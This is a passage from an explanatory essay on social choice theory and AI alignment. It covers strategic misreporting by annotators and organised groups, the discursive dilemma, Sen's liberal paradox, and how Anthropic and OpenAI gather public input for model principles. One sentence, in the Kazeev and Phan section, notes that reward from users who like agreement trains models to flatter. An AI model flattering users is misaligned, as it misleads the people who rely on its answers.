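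Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss from four sets of human choices. The participants included 19 stakeholders in a food charity and 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. A loss of 100% would mean doing no better than coin tosses.

| Subject of the choices | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 percentage points | 15.7% |
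| Language-model responses | 60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 | 41.8% |

The welfare loss is more than two fifths on the trolley problems, although the paper calls it limited. Much of this loss comes from sometimes following the minority, which also spreads welfare more evenly between people. A majority vote on each query would also be strategyproof, and would lose welfare only where a minority cared enough to outweigh the majority. The table may therefore overstate how much welfare must be lost to remove the incentive to misreport.

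Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that, if training and deployment queries match, a model fitted to pooled choices has the same impact as picking a random annotator for each query and copying that person's choice. Annotators who would honestly choose their preferred answer every time have no reason to lie, but someone who would honestly choose it 73% of the time gains by always choosing it. These results apply to an assistant that uses the fitted probabilities unchanged. Training it further to maximise reward brings back the incentive to rank rival answers lower, as group 3 did with D.

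### Paid annotators and organised groups

The theorems show that in some situation a lie would benefit the person telling it, but she has to find that lie. She needs to know how the developer combines reports, predict roughly what others will say, and care about the result. A paid annotator who compares answers to someone else's prompts may meet none of these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule". There seem to be no published measurements of how often paid annotators misreport to influence the result, and careless answers are probably a more common problem.

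A bloc of a given size is also less likely to gain by lying when there are more voters. If n people choose between two answers by coin toss, the winner's lead is usually around √n votes, so a bloc much smaller than that rarely changes the result. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) shows that, for a broad class of voting rules, as n grows, blocs much smaller than √n can almost never gain by lying, while much larger ones almost always can, and the chance rises smoothly in between. In simulations of instant runoff, *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) found that a bloc of about √n voters could make a randomly chosen candidate win about half the time.

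For a million voters, √n is only 1,000, or 0.1% of them. But this threshold applies to close contests among people who vote independently. If 60% of 10,000 people favour one of two answers, that answer leads by 2,000 votes, and a bloc of 100 cannot overturn it. However, a large dataset may contain only 100 comparisons on a particular medical topic, where ten coordinated annotators could be enough to change the result. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model must generalise from sampled annotators to a broader population, so those ten could affect the answers that many other people receive.

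Random sampling makes such coordination difficult, because a group that makes up 1% of the population will usually supply about 1% of the annotators, whereas it could supply a much larger share of open feedback from users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes screening users by showing them answers from a stronger and a weaker model and giving more weight to those who prefer the stronger model's answers. This could filter out careless users, but a group that sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would also lose influence, and a dishonest group could pass by answering these comparisons correctly and lying elsewhere.

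The theorems matter most when the voters are a few organisations, such as patient groups and medical associations, that submit official positions. Each can change the result and has staff who can study the rule, and they can coordinate. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) considers only lies whose benefit is easy to see from their best or worst possible results. Even with this limit, when there are at least three options, a rule that uses only first choices must be a dictatorship to be safe from such lies by groups of every size. With at least three voters and three options, no rule that always chooses a majority's first choice is safe either, except possibly when there are four voters and three options.

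Mishra's proposal that developers publish their voting rule therefore has a drawback, because it helps organised groups work out which lies would benefit them. Under a random dictatorship with fixed probabilities, a group acting alone gains no such advantage from publication, because reporting honestly is its best option even if it knows exactly how the rule works.

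## What happens when groups decide on written principles instead?

Groups that cannot agree on answers may still agree on written principles for an assistant to follow. There are far fewer principles than possible answers, and anyone can read and object to them. But accepting some principles logically commits people to others, so if groups vote on principles one at a time, the results can contradict each other.

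### When majorities contradict themselves

Suppose the three groups agree that the assistant should answer the medical question in full if and only if it is competent to answer and the user is entitled to full information. They then vote on each condition and on the conclusion.

| | The assistant is competent here | The user is entitled to full information | Answer in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
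| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group votes consistently and in line with its favourite answer. Group 2 trusts the assistant but wants it to add warnings, while group 3 wants a doctor to give the information. A majority accepts each condition, yet a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

This pattern is known as the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate it with three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Two judges find that there was a valid contract and two find that the defendant breached it, but only one finds both, so two vote against liability.

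The assistant answers in full if the groups vote on the conditions and let it draw the conclusion, but not if they vote on the conclusion directly. A written specification usually works the first way, because nobody can list every answer in advance. An assistant can therefore follow principles that majorities approved and still give answers that a majority opposes.

Voting on the conditions also rewards lying. If group 2 falsely votes that the assistant is not competent, only group 1 still accepts the competence condition. The assistant then doesn't answer in full, which is what group 2 wanted.

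### List and Pettit's theorem

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting procedures have the same problem. Their theorem concerns procedures that meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of individual judgments, provided that each person's own judgments are complete and logically consistent.
- Anonymity: everyone has equal weight.
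- Systematicity: whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No such procedure always produces collective judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgments are complete if, for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation, and deductively closed if the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted. This theorem applies to two or more voters whenever the propositions include two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

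The votes in the table are enough to prove the theorem for three groups. Anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the procedure accepts a proposition depends only on how many groups accept it. Two groups accept that the assistant is competent, two accept that the user is entitled to full information, and two accept that the assistant should not answer in full. The procedure must therefore accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the assistant should answer in full. That implies that the assistant is competent, which the procedure did not accept.

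The argument extends to any larger odd number of groups, n. Suppose (n − 1)/2 groups accept both conditions, one accepts only the first, one accepts only the second, and the rest accept neither. The same three propositions again have equal support. With an even number of groups, suppose half accept the conclusion and half reject it. The conclusion and its negation then have equal support.

List and Pettit show that neither Arrow's theorem nor their own follows straightforwardly from the other. They trace both to a similar requirement, that the group rank each pair of options, or judge each proposition, without considering the others.

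### A specification that can stay silent

A specification does not have to take a position on everything, so a developer might give up completeness. The same votes show that this achieves little if the other requirements remain. Suppose two votes out of three were enough to put a proposition in the document. Both conditions would go in, and deductive closure would add the conclusion, which only one group accepts. By systematicity, one vote would then have to be enough for any proposition, so the document would include both a claim that one group accepted and its negation, which the other two accepted.

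The document can therefore include only what all three groups accept. In the example, they all accept that the assistant should answer in full exactly when it is competent and the user is entitled to full information. The document would not settle whether either condition holds, so it would give the assistant no guidance.

Peter Gärdenfors in 2006, and Franz Dietrich and List in 2008, proved more general results that do not assume equal treatment. They considered procedures that respect unanimity and decide each proposition separately. If the propositions are sufficiently interconnected and the document may leave some of them undecided, any such procedure is an oligarchy, as in Weymark's theorem about rankings with gaps. This means the document contains exactly the propositions that every group in some fixed set accepts.

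Defaults can keep the specification from contradicting itself or leaving questions undecided. Suppose it accepts each of the three propositions in the table only if every group does, and otherwise accepts the proposition's negation. The result is always consistent, because all the groups accept the conclusion exactly when they all accept both conditions. But this gives up systematicity, since accepting a proposition takes all three groups while accepting its negation takes only one. In the example, the specification would treat the assistant as incompetent and the user as not entitled to full information, although two thirds of people disagree with each of these judgments.

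### Rights and unanimity can conflict

A developer might instead give each group control over its own affairs and adopt any change that every group wants. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that these two rules can conflict, a result known as the liberal paradox.

Suppose groups 1 and 2 each have the right to decide whether their own members get full answers to medical questions. Group 2 thinks such answers are dangerous and wants nobody to have them. If one group must have them, group 2 would rather be that group, because it trusts its own members to read them carefully. Group 1 thinks full answers do people good, especially the overcautious members of group 2. If only one group can have them, group 1 would choose group 2.

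| Who gets full answers | Group 1's ranking | Group 2's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Only group 2 | First | Second |
| Only group 1 | Second | Third |
| Nobody | Third | First |

The choice between "only group 1" and "nobody" affects only what group 1's members receive, so group 1 has the right to decide it, and it ranks "only group 1" higher. Similarly, group 2 uses its right to rank "nobody" above "only group 2". But both groups prefer "only group 2" to "only group 1", so following their shared preference creates a cycle in which each of the three options ranks below another. Letting both groups have full answers does not help, because group 2 would use its right to decline them.

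Mishra's claim about universal alignment rests mainly on Sen's theorem. Sen proved that no rule that works for every possible set of individual preferences can both respect unanimous preferences and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. Leaving pairs unranked does not help, since respecting either a unanimous preference or a person's final say requires a definite ranking.

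If both groups exercise their rights, only group 1 gets full answers, although both would prefer that only group 2 got them. Sen responded that unanimity should sometimes give way, because people's preferences about one another's private affairs should not always count. Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people could waive their rights. Group 1 could give up full answers if group 2 agreed to accept them. But each group would be tempted to break the agreement, so somebody would have to enforce it.

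A specification that guarantees both group rights and unanimity therefore needs to state which takes priority when they conflict. They don't conflict if each group cares only about what its own members receive, as with personalised answers.

### Asking the public for principles

The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. A language model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, and its choices replace some of the human comparisons used to train the reward model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write the principles.

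Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying together the shares of each group that agreed with it. If 90% of each of two groups agree, the score is 0.81. If 99% of one and 30% of the other agree, the score is about 0.30. Group size doesn't affect the score, so even a small group could keep a statement out.

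The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written. A small model trained on it showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's version and did about as well on tests of mathematics and language understanding. Some participants had wanted the common good to come before individual liberty and others had wanted the reverse, so the constitution included neither view, and only the record of votes preserved the disagreement. Anthropic's researchers settled the disagreement by choosing the scoring rule and the cut-off, and by merging and rewording statements.

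Statements chosen one at a time may conflict with each other. Constitutional AI also trains a single reward model on comparisons between answers, so any conflict between principles is reduced to one score per answer.

### Working backwards from answers

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI inferred principles from people's judgments of answers to prompts. About 1,000 participants living in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, and explained their rankings. The researchers had generated three of the four answers to each prompt to reflect different opinions about how best to respond.

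OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same answers according to the document, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The average also does not show how disagreement was distributed. It would be 80% if everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings, or if a fifth of people disagreed with all of them.

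Researchers and a language model then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to people's rankings. This approach can also fail because of the discursive dilemma. In the medical example, most people reject the full answer. But most also disagree with each reason for rejecting it, namely that the assistant is incompetent or that the user is not entitled to full information, so no principle held by a majority would explain the majority's choice.

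OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, defer or reject. They considered risks that people ranking individual answers might miss, such as large-scale political manipulation. The researchers did not check the final proposals with participants. OpenAI published the rankings, so other researchers can study who disagreed. Its own work focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research, which might lead to several sets of defaults instead of one.

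OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company clarified parts of the Model Spec in September 2025 in response to this work.

### Who settles contested questions now?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) resolves conflicts between instructions mainly by ranking their sources. In the October 2025 version, the order is root rules, system rules, developers (businesses that build products on OpenAI's models), users and guidelines. Only OpenAI can write root and system rules, while developers and users can override guidelines implicitly. The changes OpenAI listed for August 2026 added guidance on false or unsupported premises but did not alter this order.

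The Model Spec gives up anonymity, one of the conditions in List and Pettit's theorem. If a hospital builds an assistant and instructs it to refer medical questions to doctors, group 3 gets its favourite answer, and a member of group 1 cannot overrule the hospital by asking for more detail. Without that instruction, each user has more control. When two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. This usually satisfies both rules, because most root rules are prohibitions, but every group ranked refusal last.

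The Model Spec is meant to preserve disagreement in answers on contested subjects. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an earlier version that called for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

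Any OpenAI employee can propose changes, and a group drawn from several departments approves them. OpenAI reports that staff can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. But colleagues at one company probably disagree less than the groups their models serve.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on the model's own judgment. It compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who must serve people with deeply opposed views. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones, but it should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Businesses that use Claude can change some of these defaults.

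Anthropic also set a few absolute prohibitions, and Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing. In most other conflicts, Claude weighs the considerations within priorities that Anthropic's staff wrote. Claude therefore still presents the disagreement when it tells users about a dispute, but when it has to act, it resolves the disagreement with its own judgment, within those limits.

Each company thus decides how much say everyone else gets. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that this makes alignment a matter of governance as well as engineering. A system can pursue its objective perfectly and transparently and still serve one group at another's expense. On this view, affected communities need ways to challenge and change the rules.

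### Negotiating standards for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think aggregated preferences are the wrong target. Annotators in RLHF typically judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than report what they want for themselves. They conclude that developers should aim at standards that suit the system's role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. In the medical example, the groups might agree that a reference tool for clinicians should answer in full, a general assistant should add warnings, and a hospital helpline should refer callers to a doctor.

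List and Pettit's theorem does not apply if the groups negotiate over the whole document, because a group can then accept a clause it dislikes in return for one it wants, which violates systematicity. Negotiation also doesn't require putting the groups' utilities on a common scale. The groups could also agree to protect particular interests from a majority. For example, most users might enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto.

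The groups might not agree on principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use standards the groups would hypothetically accept, which would also avoid the burden of actual negotiations. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each group could run its own. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when one group's system harms others, but hope that people would at least negotiate minimal safety standards. They also expect groups to agree on norms much more easily than on how to rank every outcome.

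Appealing to hypothetical agreement gives a lot of power to whoever works out what the groups would have accepted. Norms are plausibly easier to agree on, but agreeing on them may not settle much of the groups' disagreement. In the voting example, all three groups accept the rule for answering in full but disagree about whether it applies. Like a veto, a bargain favours any group that likes the existing arrangement, because that group can hold out for better terms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that the starting position must be fair, but leave open what fairness requires.

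### A floor that nobody can vote away

Another objection, from Kazeev and Phan (2026) in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, is that an agreement may endorse harmful values if the people negotiating it hold them. Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI systems to be competent within three fixed constraints: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They use "lawfulness" to mean supporting rules that apply predictably to everyone, not obeying every statute.

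Above this floor, they want AI systems to adapt to different people by following local conventions and, on questions such as individualism versus collectivism, presenting the range of reasonable views. But they argue that popular values are often a poor guide. For example, they cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. People also tend to reward answers that agree with them, which trains models to flatter.

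One objection is that public participation gives norms a legitimacy that a fixed floor lacks. Kazeev and Phan reply that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms, as when majorities have supported discrimination. They add that RLHF is hardly democratic, since it follows whichever preferences a developer paid to collect.

Another objection is that the floor reflects Western values. Its defenders accept that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each part has a test other than popularity. Accuracy is tested against the facts, competence by results, honesty by whether a system's statements match its own estimates, and lawfulness by whether rules apply uniformly.

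These tests exclude less than the paper's examples suggest. Kazeev and Phan leave a question open to different values if no external benchmark makes one side straightforwardly correct and both sides respect the floor. Physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. Evidence can show that it harms children, but not how to weigh that harm against parents' authority. Part of this dispute seems to meet both conditions. Ruling out one side would then require a further moral commitment, such as one to children's rights.

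They say the boundaries are open to debate, and want developers to publish the floor, explain it and let affected communities challenge it. They think existing benchmarks, audits and safety institutes can oversee it without a new institution. One difficulty, if LaCroix is right, is that the organisations that run the tests would also need to answer to the people affected.

Settling questions of fact can still help groups that disagree about values. In the medical example, the assistant's competence is largely a question of fact, so a developer could test it instead of holding a vote. If the assistant passes and every group accepts the result, group 3 no longer has a reason to oppose the full answer. Groups 1 and 3 then support both conditions and the conclusion, so the majority is consistent. If the assistant fails, all three groups reject the full answer. The contradiction disappears either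 way, but if the assistant passes, group 2 still loses the vote on what users are entitled to know.
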